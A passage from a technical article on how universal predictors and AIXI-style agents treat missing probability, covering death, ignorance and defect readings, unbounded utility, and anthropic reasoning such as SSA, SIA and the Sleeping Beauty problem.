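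This comparison assumes that another digit always comes. Suppose instead that the forecaster assigns the missing 0.1 to "stop", and that the sequence ends after nine digits. Reserving that 0.1 adds 9 × 0.105, or 0.95, to the forecaster's loss over the nine digits, and the ending adds a further $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The rescaled forecaster avoids the 0.95, but its loss is infinite when the sequence ends because it gave that outcome probability zero.

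A language model that is not tight gives some of its probability to endless texts, which raises the log loss of every finished text by the same amount, whatever its length. If half the probability goes to endless texts, conditioning on the text ending doubles the probability of every finished text and lowers its log loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

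## Agents that choose by predictions with missing probability

An agent that acts on its predictions has to account for the missing probability in $M$, which a forecaster who only names the more likely digit can ignore. One action may leave more probability missing than another, so the agent must assign a value to the missing part to compare them.

The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. An environment gives the probability of each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it uses a universal mixture,

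$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t),$$

where $a$ stands for actions, $e$ for percepts, and ν runs over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Simpler environments have larger weights. AIXI then picks the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward. Hutter expected this agent to be universally optimal, but he also found that, for agents, there are no useful bounds that depend only on the complexity of the true environment, as Solomonoff's convergence theorem provides for predictors.

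The environments in the mixture can fall silent like the programs in $M$, so ξ is a semimeasure too. AIXI's expected reward for a plan is usually

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\sum_{h}r_t(h)\,\nu(h),$$

where $h$ runs over the histories of $t$ cycles that the plan can lead to, $r_t(h)$ is the last reward in $h$, and the discount $\gamma_t$ makes later rewards count for less. If a history stops after five cycles, it contributes five rewards and nothing more. The formula therefore already gives missing probability a value of zero.

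### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) illustrate this formula with a small "perilous" environment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent chooses action 1 or 2, and the reward equals the action's number. Each time the agent chooses 2, everything stops with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has discount $2^{-t}$.

An agent that always chooses 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses 2 receives its reward at step t with probability $2^{-t}$, so its expected total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and always choosing 1 is better. If we normalise, the reward after action 2 is certain to arrive, so the expected total from always choosing 2 rises to 2, and that plan is better.

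Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for action 1 to −2 and for action 2 to −1. Under the original formula, the safe plan is then worth −2 and the risky plan −1/3, so the risky plan is better even without normalising. This happens because the safe plan has a total discount of 1, since every reward is received, while the risky plan's expected total discount is only 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Subtracting 3 from each reward therefore lowers the safe plan's value by 3 and the risky plan's by only 1. Subtracting 1/2 would have made the two plans equal. When predictions sum to one, every plan has the same expected total discount, so adding a constant to all the rewards cannot change the ranking.

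Three readings of the missing probability lead to three valuations.

| Reading | Always 2 | Always 1 | Always 2, rewards less 3 | Always 1, rewards less 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 4/3 | 1 | −5/3 | −2 |
| Defect, removed by normalising | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

### Loss as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the semimeasure loss as the agent's probability of dying. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and takes no further action. They compare this with a more familiar model of death, a state the agent can never leave. To any environment, they add a "death percept" that has reward 0 and probability equal to the loss, and that repeats forever once it occurs. The new environment has no missing probability, and every plan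 has the same value in it as in the old one. An agent that uses the standard formula therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, though nobody has specified this.

Death, which counts as zero reward, is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

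AIXI can learn how dangerous its environment is only from experiences it survives. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the perilous environment and to a safe copy, in which action 2 always gives a reward. The risky plan has value 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the safe copy, an average of 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2. Each time it survives, the odds in favour of the safe copy double. After ten survivals they are 1,024 to 1, and the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at 1/2050, even if the true chance is 1/2.

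Martin and colleagues prove that this happens generally. On any history, the weight of a risky environment never rises relative to that of its normalised copy, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the next step tends to zero along its actual history. This limit matters little in the perilous environment, because an agent that always chooses 2 is certain to die eventually. The false confidence is also rare there, since only one agent in 1,024 survives ten risky choices.

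An agent that avoids the danger never gains this confidence. With a weight of 0.8 on the perilous environment, the risky plan is worth 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.93, so the agent chooses action 1. Action 1 gives the same reward in both environments, so the weight stays at 0.8 and the agent keeps choosing action 1 forever. Martin and colleagues give a similar example with a cliff, in which the agent becomes sure that it will live but still believes that jumping would kill it.

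They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety measure, since an agent that prefers death would end itself as soon as it could, before it improved itself to a dangerous level. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a risk. The measure also depends on how the agent represents death. If its model includes a death percept with a reward lower than any other, the preference for death disappears.

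An older definition of value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts the rewards up to step m only in histories that reach step m, and then lets m grow without limit. A history that ends in the agent's death therefore contributes nothing, not even the rewards already received. In the perilous environment, the chance of surviving m risky steps is $2^{-m}$, so the risky plan is worth 0 instead of 2/3. Like the measure mixture, this definition depends on what happens over an endless future, which makes it hard to approximate. For at least some universal machines, no program can produce estimates that settle on even a nearly optimal plan for AIXI under the iterative definition. A program can do this under the usual definition, which counts each reward when it arrives.

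Interpreting the missing probability as the agent's chance of death requires evidence that programs that stop producing output correspond to real dangers. Martin and colleagues show that the loss of some semimeasure can represent any sequence of death probabilities, but this does not show that the loss in AIXI's mixture tracks the agent's actual risks. A program that gets stuck in a loop after a thousand percepts adds to the loss at that point whether or not anything threatens the agent. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match the chance of death.

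The value of zero also needs a justification. Wyeth and Hutter make the choice of value explicit by letting the designer assign a utility to every history, whether it ends or not. An early death after a good life can then have a different value from an early death after a bad one.

### Loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, since something may still happen after a hypothesis stops making predictions. They therefore replace the semimeasure with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents incomplete knowledge. The set contains every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the four-program example, the 1/8 missing at the first digit can be split between 0 and 1 in any way, so the probability that the first digit is 0 can be anywhere from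 1/2 to 5/8.

A semimeasure gives weights only to events of the form "the sequence begins with x", but an agent may care about more complicated events. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem provides a way to weight those too. If a semimeasure gives the empty string weight 1, then exactly one probability measure $P$ on finite and infinite sequences together matches its string weights, and this is the measure given by adding "stop". The weight of an event is then the probability under $P$ of the infinite sequences in it, plus the probability of each finite string whose infinite continuations all belong to the event.

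In the example, the event "the first digit is 1" gets weight 1/8 from the endless 1s and 1/4 from the program that prints a single 1 and stops. The event "every digit is 1" has weight only 1/8, because the single 1 could be followed by a 0. The event containing all infinite sequences has weight 1, although the weights of "begins with 0" and "begins with 1" sum to only 7/8.

With weights for all events, we can value a bet. For a bet with non-negative payoff $f$, the Choquet integral is

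$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

The integral divides the payoff into layers, multiplies each layer by the weight of the event that the payoff reaches it, and adds the results. Suppose a bet pays 6 if the first digit is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The payoff is at least 2 on every sequence, so the first two units count in full. The next four are paid only if the first digit is 0, which has weight 1/2, so they add 2 and the integral is 4.

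This is the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, reached by giving all the missing probability to the digit that pays less, which makes 0 and 1 equally likely. Under the death reading, the same bet is worth 3.75, because the missing 1/8 pays nothing, and normalising gives 4.29. For bounded payoffs, the Choquet integral of a semimeasure extended in this way is always the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the plan whose worst-case expected payoff is highest.

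Suppose the only possible rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2. After the predictions stop, the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky plan's ordinary rewards are worth 2/3. The steps after the predictions stop have an expected total discount of 2/3, so the worst case adds another 2/3 and the plan is worth 4/3. The agent therefore chooses 2 even though it assumes the worst. Subtracting 3 from every reward also subtracts 3 from the worst-case reward at each step, so the ranking of plans does not change.

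The result depends on which rewards are possible. If the list of possible rewards includes 0, the worst continuation gives 0, the risky plan is worth 2/3, and the agent switches to action 1, even though no action in this environment ever gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value if the possible rewards form a finite set with 0 as its lowest member. Ordinary AIXI's behaviour with such rewards is therefore no evidence for one reading over the other.

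The worst-case valuation can also be easier to approximate. If the utility is non-negative and continuous, and a program can produce rising lower bounds on it and on the semimeasure, then a program can also produce rising lower bounds on the Choquet integral. Until a program prints something, its weight is multiplied by the utility of the worst possible outcome. Each symbol it prints rules out some continuations, so the worst case can only stay the same or improve. Under the death reading, negative rewards can make the estimate fall, because finding another program that gives a reward of −1 lowers it. The practical gain is limited because programs could already approximate a nearly optimal AIXI without this result, but it does help in proofs that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges.

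Continuity means roughly that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Without it, there may be no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that receives an undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

The main weakness of this reading is its pessimism. Not knowing how to divide the 1/8 is not by itself a reason to expect the least favourable division, as Wyeth and Hutter admit. They suggest that it may be better to look for a philosophically justified normalisation.

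### Loss as a defect

On the defect reading, the missing probability is a fault in the predictor, and normalising removes it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a case where normalising clearly helps. They study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses one universal sequence predictor for both its own actions and its percepts. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

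The simplest example is an environment where each percept is a single digit that copies the agent's last action. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule. Actions and percepts then alternate to form the doubled-digit sequence from Lattimore and colleagues' work, with actions in the odd places and percepts in the even ones. Joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. If we interpret missing probability as the probability of death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in an environment where it cannot die.

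Wyeth and Hutter prove that after Solomonoff normalisation, the probability of the correct percept tends to one for every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. The failure without normalisation depends on actions chosen to cause it, and nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose them.

In the perilous environment, normalising has the opposite effect. There the missing probability really is a chance that the rewards will stop, so an agent that normalises it away expects 2 from a plan that delivers 2/3 on average. Anyone who normalises therefore has to argue that the missing probability contains no information about danger, or make sure that the hypotheses represent danger in some other way, such as an explicit death percept.

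### Agents that predict other agents

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own mixture, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI. One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.4?" The program may itself use the oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

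The oracle also has to answer questions about programs that may never output anything. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 3/8, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were a single number between 3/8 and 1/2, which is the range in the credal set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls the choice of number arbitrary but consistent, because a program gets the same completion when it runs inside another program. The completed predictions sum to one, so an agent that uses them doesn't need to assign a value to missing probability, but the arbitrary choice can still affect what the agent does.

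*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that this completion helps with prediction. Suppose a model sets only lower and upper limits on the probability of some digits and leaves the other digits open. Then, for any source whose probabilities stay within these limits, the oracle-based universal predictor's probabilities approach the permitted ranges with probability one. This result covers rules that hold only some of the time, a case that Lattimore and colleagues left open for $M_{\text{norm}}$. It does not settle their question, because it concerns a different predictor.

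The proof constructs a combined predictor that uses the model's predictions wherever the model makes them and the universal predictor's predictions everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, this combined predictor is one of the hypotheses, so the universal predictor dominates it, and the combined predictor's total advantage under logarithmic scoring stays below a fixed bound. This construction does not work for $M$, because no program can approximate $M$'s predictions from below.

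In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) put the agent inside the world it predicts. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts, encoded in binary. The program may stop when either an action or a percept is due. They assign the missing probability to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. This is a broader version of the death reading, and the agent still needs a value for that symbol before it can plan. The agent's predictions and values also depend on which binary codes represent the actions and percepts.

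Meulemans and colleagues consider it a drawback that a reflective oracle lets programs that never produce an output influence the mixture in a way unrelated to their simplicity. They therefore propose the reflective universal inductor oracle, which answers queries about the mixture itself and leaves the missing probability out. However, all agents that use it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning. Predictions made with a reflective oracle also still converge despite the arbitrary contributions, provided the true universe never stops producing output.

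### Utility without an upper limit

Even with no probability missing, expected utility may not exist, as in the urn example, where two draws made every probability definite but left the expected number of tickets infinite. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under priors like Solomonoff's, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded. There, the agent chooses an input to an unknown function. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to agents that act repeatedly.

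Suppose that a prior gives a program of k digits a weight of about $2^{-k}$, and that a program can, given any number m, find a string of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least m. For each n, there is then an environment that ignores the agent's actions, searches for percepts worth at least $2^n$, and delivers them. Its program consists of a fixed part plus a description of n, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ digits, so its weight is at least some constant times $1/n^2$. It therefore contributes at least that constant times $2^n/n^2$ to the expected utility of every plan. This contribution grows without limit as n increases, so every plan's expected utility is infinite, or undefined if utility has no lower limit either.

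De Blanc's proof covers any prior whose weights on computable environments stay above some positive computable function. It uses the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. This number exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n, so the utilities grow faster than the weights shrink, even when the weights shrink much faster than $1/n^2$.

Unlike with the urn's predictions, more data do not solve the problem here, because an environment can reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then deliver the enormous utility. Cancelling the environments that treat two plans equally does not make the plans comparable either, because some environments give a utility of $2^n$ only after one action and others give it only after the alternative. The differences between the plans include arbitrarily large positive and negative terms, and they have no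 definite sum.

Bounding the utility function removes the divergence, and de Blanc calls this perhaps the simplest approach. Utility in standard AIXI is already bounded, because its rewards lie in a fixed range and the discounts have a finite sum.

But a bound can still determine the answer. Suppose the environments just described have weights in proportion to $1/n^2$ and we cap utility at $2^{20}$. All those with n above 20 then give the same utility, and they account for most of the expected utility. Raising the cap to $2^{21}$ increases the total by about 90%. This is not a problem if the agent's preferences really level off at the cap. If the cap is only there to make the sum converge, the agent's choices may depend on an arbitrary number, as the probabilities after a single serial number do.

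De Blanc lists several other ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, but then the agent no longer considers every computable environment. Another is to let utility depend on the world itself rather than on the agent's percepts. The theorem then no longer applies, but convergence has to be checked for each utility function.

Another option is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity, and he writes that every plan then has a finite expected utility. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives the i-th program weight $2^{-i}$, because the i-th program's output has a complexity of at most about $2\log_2 i$. It is false for weights like Solomonoff's. With those weights, the numbers with k binary digits can have a total weight of about $1/k^2$, up to a constant factor, and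 at least half of them have a complexity of roughly k or more. Environments that output such numbers therefore add at least a constant times $1/k$ to the expected utility for each k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

The strongest case against bounding utility comes from people who think saving another life always matters just as much, however many others are already safe. Their utility has no upper limit, so a bound would change what they value. If they keep it unbounded and use a universal prior, their expected utility diverges in the same way, because a short program can describe a world with an enormous population.

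## Counting observers under a universal prior

Enormous populations can make expected utilities diverge. They can also make probabilities diverge if a reasoner gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. Philosophers disagree about whether to add this weight, and their standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan but can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

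Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Beauty reasons as if she were drawn at random from the observers in the actual world. If we count each waking as an observer, heads has probability 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be her. Heads has weight 1/2 × 1 and tails 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. People who defend these answers call themselves halfers and thirders, respectively. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her probability of heads rises to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA.

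An analogy with a lottery gives some support to SIA. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines an experimenter who flips a coin and picks people at random from a large pool of volunteers, ten on heads and a thousand on tails. A volunteer who gets picked should think tails 100 times as probable as heads, and Olum argues that people should reason about their own existence in the same way. If the experimenter had instead promised you a place whatever the coin did, you would learn nothing about the coin from being picked, as under SSA. Olum objects that at most ten people could have had such a promise, whereas everyone who exists can reason in the same way. The philosopher John Leslie, quoted by Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, objects that reasoning like Olum's treats us as "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming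 embodied". The dispute is still open, and Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, offers a new argument for 1/3 and calls every published defence of 1/2 untenable.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives formulas for comparing two hypotheses, which extend to any number of worlds. Suppose world $i$ has prior probability $p_i$ and contains $N_i$ observers, of whom $n_i(x)$ have exactly your evidence $x$. The marginal likelihoods are then

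$$m_{\text{SSA}}(x)=\sum_i p_i\,\frac{n_i(x)}{N_i},\qquad m_{\text{SIA}}(x)=\sum_i p_i\,n_i(x).$$

The SSA fraction never exceeds 1, so that total is always finite if the prior is proper. Its value depends on who counts as an observer, a choice philosophers call the reference class. As Neal points out, SIA removes that dependence by cancelling $N_i$. This also removes the divisor that kept the total finite.

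### The expected population

Suppose your only evidence is that you are an observer. Let $p_n$ be the prior probability that the world contains $n$ observers. SIA gives that possibility the weight $np_n$, and Kopf and colleagues write the rescaled probability as

$$P(n)=\frac{n\,p_n}{E},\qquad E=\sum_n n\,p_n.$$

The divisor $E$ is the expected population under the prior. SIA therefore gives probabilities only if $E$ is finite and greater than zero, which a proper prior doesn't guarantee.

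Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty $n$ times with probability proportional to $1/n^2$. Dividing by $\pi^2/6$ makes these probabilities sum to one and gives a single waking probability 0.61. SIA multiplies each probability by $n$, which leaves weights proportional to $1/n$, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. If the number of wakings is limited to a million, SIA gives a single waking probability 0.069. If the limit is a trillion, it gives 0.035. This probability tends to zero as the limit rises, and so does the probability of every other number of wakings. Under SSA, the probability of a single waking is 0.61 with either limit or with none.

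If the chance of $n$ wakings is proportional to $1/n^3$, the prior expected number of wakings is 1.37. Because this is finite, SIA gives well-defined probabilities, and it lowers the probability of a single waking from 0.83 to 0.61. The new probabilities are proportional to $1/n^2$, so every number of wakings has a definite probability, but the expected number is infinite. Beauty is in the same position as someone who has drawn ticket 1 from the urn twice.

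Sometimes raising the limit doesn't lead to a single answer. In *The Ultimate Sleeping Beauty Problem*, an online discussion, the experimenters toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes $n$ tosses, they wake Beauty $3^n$ times and ask her each time how probable it is that $n$ is even. A halfer says 1/3. A thirder has to add up the weights $(3/2)^n$, whose sum is infinite. The even numbers hold about 60% of the weight if we stop adding at a large even $n$, and about 40% if we stop at a large odd $n$. One contributor averages the two to get 1/2, but another objects that this depends on an arbitrary grouping of the outcomes.

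### Every universal prior over worlds fails

A universal prior over worlds gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis about what the world contains. One of these is that some process tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and, if this takes $k$ tosses, creates $2^k$ observers. That number has probability $2^{-k}$, so the expected population is

$$2\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14+8\times\tfrac18+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

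If the hypothesis has prior weight $w$, it adds $w+w+w+\dots$ to the expected population under the prior. This sum is infinite for any $w > 0$, so SIA has no finite total to divide by.

The hypotheses don't need to involve chance. Consider, for each $n$, the hypothesis that there are exactly $n$ observers. A universal prior based on program length gives it a weight of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$. To describe $n$, a program can first give the number of binary digits in $n$, using the doubling code described earlier, and then the digits themselves. A number near a million has 20 digits. The number 20 is 10100 in binary, which becomes 12 digits in the doubling code, so the description takes 32 digits plus a fixed amount. In general,

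$$K(n)\le\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n+\text{constant},$$

and therefore, for some positive constant $c$,

$$n\,2^{-K(n)}\ \ge\ \frac{c}{(\log_2 n)^2}.$$

The sum of these terms diverges quickly. There are $2^{k-1}$ numbers with $k$ binary digits, and each contributes at least $c/k^2$. The 20-digit numbers together contribute at least 1,310$c$, and the 40-digit numbers at least 343 million $c$.

All the worlds in this calculation are finite. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* discusses the further difficulty that SIA makes an infinite universe infinitely more probable than any finite one.

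The odds between two worlds of fixed size remain definite. Neal describes two cosmological theories that are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, one with about ten trillion intelligent species and the other with about ten. Under SIA, the odds are a trillion to one for the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this absurd and calls someone who accepts it a presumptuous philosopher. The infinite total doesn't affect this ratio, since it involves only two finite weights. In Rényi's terms, each theory has a definite probability given that one of the two is true, but not when the alternatives include every other computable world.

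### Which evidence makes the total finite

Some improper priors give predictions after only a little data, and SIA can recover in the same way. Suppose that, in the experiment with chances proportional to $1/n^2$, someone tells Beauty that this is her first waking. Every hypothesis includes exactly one first waking, so $n_i(x)=1$ for each of them and the SIA total is the sum of the chances, which is 1. The probability that she wakes only once is then 0.61. More generally, if no world contains more than a thousand observers with your exact evidence, the SIA total is at most 1,000.

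A universal prior has no such limit, for the same reason that more data did not help with unbounded utility. Let $x$ be everything you have observed, including any message telling you that you are the first. Some program stores $x$, creates $2^k$ observers with probability $2^{-k}$, and shows $x$ to each of them. Its weight is tiny, but SIA multiplies it by an infinite expected number of observers, so the total is infinite after any finite amount of evidence.

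### The doomsday argument

About 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two are equally probable before we consider our place in the sequence. Olum uses these figures to set out the doomsday argument, which Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter developed.

Under SSA, the chance of being the 60 billionth person is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. That favours the small total by 1,000 to 1 and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.999. SIA first favours the large total by 1,000 to 1 because it contains more people, so the two factors cancel, leaving the probability at 0.5. Kopf and colleagues show that this cancellation is general. After you learn your birth rank, SIA gives the original prior with the impossible totals removed and the rest rescaled. This works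 even if the prior expected population is infinite, provided the prior is proper, because only one person in each history has a given rank.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument also uses an improper prior. It gives each total population $N$ a weight of $1/N$, which favours no particular scale. Under SSA, a known rank $r$ has likelihood $1/N$, so the weight becomes $1/N^2$ for every $N$ from $r$ upwards. These weights have a finite sum, so the posterior is proper, although the expected total population is infinite. Under SIA, an extra factor of $N$ restores the weight to $1/N$, and the sum diverges. The urn with unit weights has the same $1/N$ weights after a single draw.

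The table gives the probability that more than 1.2 trillion people will ever live, which is 20 times the number born so far.

| Upper limit on $N$ | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand trillion | 0.050 | 0.69 |
| A trillion trillion | 0.050 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.050 | no value |

Kopf and colleagues remark that it would be more natural to apply the $1/N$ weighting to the histories before considering who is in them. Combined with SIA, that weighting makes the total diverge. Their cancellation of the doomsday argument therefore requires a prior that makes very large populations improbable enough that their total weight is finite.

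Gott applied similar reasoning to time. Given that our species is about 200,000 years old, he gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* traces this rule to a prior weight of $1/T$ on the total duration $T$. A 2008 sequel with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age*, adds a factor of $T$ that the earlier analysis lacked and finds that the rule then needs a prior weight of $1/T^2$. This factor weights durations in the same way that SIA's factor of $N$ weights populations. In both cases, a prior weight that falls one power faster restores Gott's answer, so the prediction depends as much on the choice of prior as on the choice between SSA and SIA.

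### Betting on the number of wakings

Thirders often defend their answer with bets. Suppose that at each waking Beauty chooses between a ticket that pays \$2 on heads and one that pays \$1 on tails. She collects once on heads and twice on tails, so either ticket earns an average of \$1 over the experiment. Someone whose probability of heads is 1/3 would value the two tickets equally. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, reaches the same answer for a Beauty who maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings.

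But if the experimenters honour only Monday's bet, Beauty breaks even at even odds and should bet like a halfer. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* argues that the disagreement depends entirely on whether payoffs from every waking count. The betting defence therefore supports SIA only for someone who already cares about the total payoff over all wakings.

The experiment with chances proportional to $1/n^2$ creates a problem for that person. A ticket that pays a million dollars if there is just one waking is worth about \$608,000 on average. A ticket that pays \$1 at every waking if there is more than one has an infinite average payout, so Beauty should prefer it, even if we raise the million to any other finite sum. She therefore bets as if a single waking had probability zero. One might conclude that the right SIA probability is zero for every number of wakings,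 including one.

A series of bets shows what is wrong with that. At each waking, for every positive whole number $k$, Beauty chooses between two tickets. The first pays \$10 if there are exactly $k$ wakings, and the second pays $2^{-k}$ dollars if there are not. For a given $k$, the first ticket pays an average of $10\times k\times0.61/k^2$ dollars over the experiment, or about \$6.08 divided by $k$. The second has an infinite average, because it pays a fixed amount at every waking and the expected number of wakings is infinite. So for each $k$ separately, Beauty should choose the second ticket.

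Suppose there are $N$ wakings. If she always takes the first ticket, exactly one ticket pays each day, the one for $k=N$, and she earns \$10 a day. If she always takes the second, she earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … with one term missing, which is less than \$1 a day. The first policy earns more than ten times as much for every $N$, even though each choice that led her to the second looked infinitely better.

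The loss is certain only if the experimenters offer infinitely many bets on each day. If they offer only the first thousand, the average from always taking the second ticket is still infinite, and doing so is no longer certain to do worse, because it would pay more if $N$ were very large. But it does worse with probability 0.9994, so if Beauty followed the advice to maximise her expected total, she would be choosing the second ticket for the sake of outcomes with a combined chance of about 1 in 1,600.

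Logarithmic scoring doesn't help either. If Beauty receives a logarithmic penalty at every waking, her expected total penalty is infinite whatever probabilities she states, because the expected number of wakings is infinite and she must give almost every $N$ a probability below 1/2. In the original problem, her expected total penalty is lowest when she states a probability of 1/3 for heads.

### Thirders and countable additivity

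In 2010 the philosopher Jacob Ross used the divergence to make an argument about the foundations of probability. *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson, 2013) quotes his Generalised Thirder Principle, which requires Beauty's credence (degree of belief) in each hypothesis to be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she wakes if it is true. This is SIA with wakings as observers. Ross argued that the usual arguments for 1/3 commit their supporters to this principle.

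Ross's problem case has $2^n$ wakings with probability $2^{-n}$, so each hypothesis gets the same weight, as in the urn. Countable additivity requires the credences in infinitely many separate hypotheses to sum to the credence that one of them is true, which here is 1. Equal credences can't do this, because their sum is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is positive. Ross concluded that a reasoner who accepts both principles can face a rational dilemma, a situation in which no set of credences is fully rational.

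Thirders might give up countable additivity instead, but Ross (2012), in *All roads lead to violations of countable additivity*, mentions three reasons to keep it. It plays a role in scientific reasoning, it follows from conglomerability (the property that fails for Stone's die), and reasoners who violate it can lose money for certain. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* constructs such a loss for reasoners who give every whole number probability zero. Each of them is certain that the next number revealed will be larger than all those before it, and so will pay \$1 for a ticket that returns \$2 if it is. With ten numbers and one bettor for every possible order of revealing them, the $k$-th number revealed is the largest so far for at most one bettor in $k$. The group therefore wins at most 29% of its bets, but needs to win half to break even.

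Weatherson tries to keep the answer of 1/3 without the general principle. He argues that Beauty's credences, conditional on this being her first waking, should match the chances, and that the same holds conditional on its being her last. In the original problem, the first condition makes "Monday and heads" as probable as "Monday and tails", and the second makes it as probable as "Tuesday and tails", so each has probability 1/3. If tails leads to three wakings, the two conditions don't determine her credence in the middle one, and Weatherson's rules allow a credence of 1/5 in heads, where Ross's principle requires 1/4.

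Ross replied to an earlier version of this argument that its reasoning leads back to the general principle. Weatherson concedes that the earlier version used a phrase in two senses and offers two replacements. Even if they succeed, Beauty would have to give unequal credence to wakings she can't tell apart when the chances are proportional to $1/n^2$. The total then stays finite only if the wakings between the first and the last get less and less credence on average as $n$ grows.

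The paper with the ten-number bet accepts countable additivity and attributes the problem to Ross's example. It points out that nobody could carry out the experiment in our world, or in any world with a steady risk of death. If each waking carries a 1% chance of dying, the expected number of wakings can't exceed 100. The paper also proposes that rational credences must always give a finite expected number of wakings, and supports this with a story about a prisoner. One of two groups of scientists will decide how often she wakes in a dull cell, and each has already drawn a number from a distribution with an infinite mean. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches groups, and she accepts. The judge then reveals the first group's number and offers to let her switch back for twice that number. She accepts again, because her expected sentence would otherwise be infinite, and ends up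 with twice her original sentence.

This requirement is a bigger problem for thirders than the paper acknowledges. If the chance of $n$ wakings is proportional to $1/n^3$, a thirder's credences sum to one but give an infinite expected number of wakings, which violates the requirement. A halfer in the same experiment expects 1.37 wakings and satisfies it. A risk of death would solve the problem for Beauty, but not for a universal prior, which also gives weight to worlds where nobody faces that risk.

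### Limits on populations and payoffs

The simplest way to restore a finite total is to exclude every world with more than some maximum number of observers. Olum's lottery, the analogy that makes SIA plausible, already has such a maximum, which suggests a reason to impose one. A pool of a million volunteers can't supply more than a million subjects, and an infinite pool can't give every member the same positive chance of being picked.

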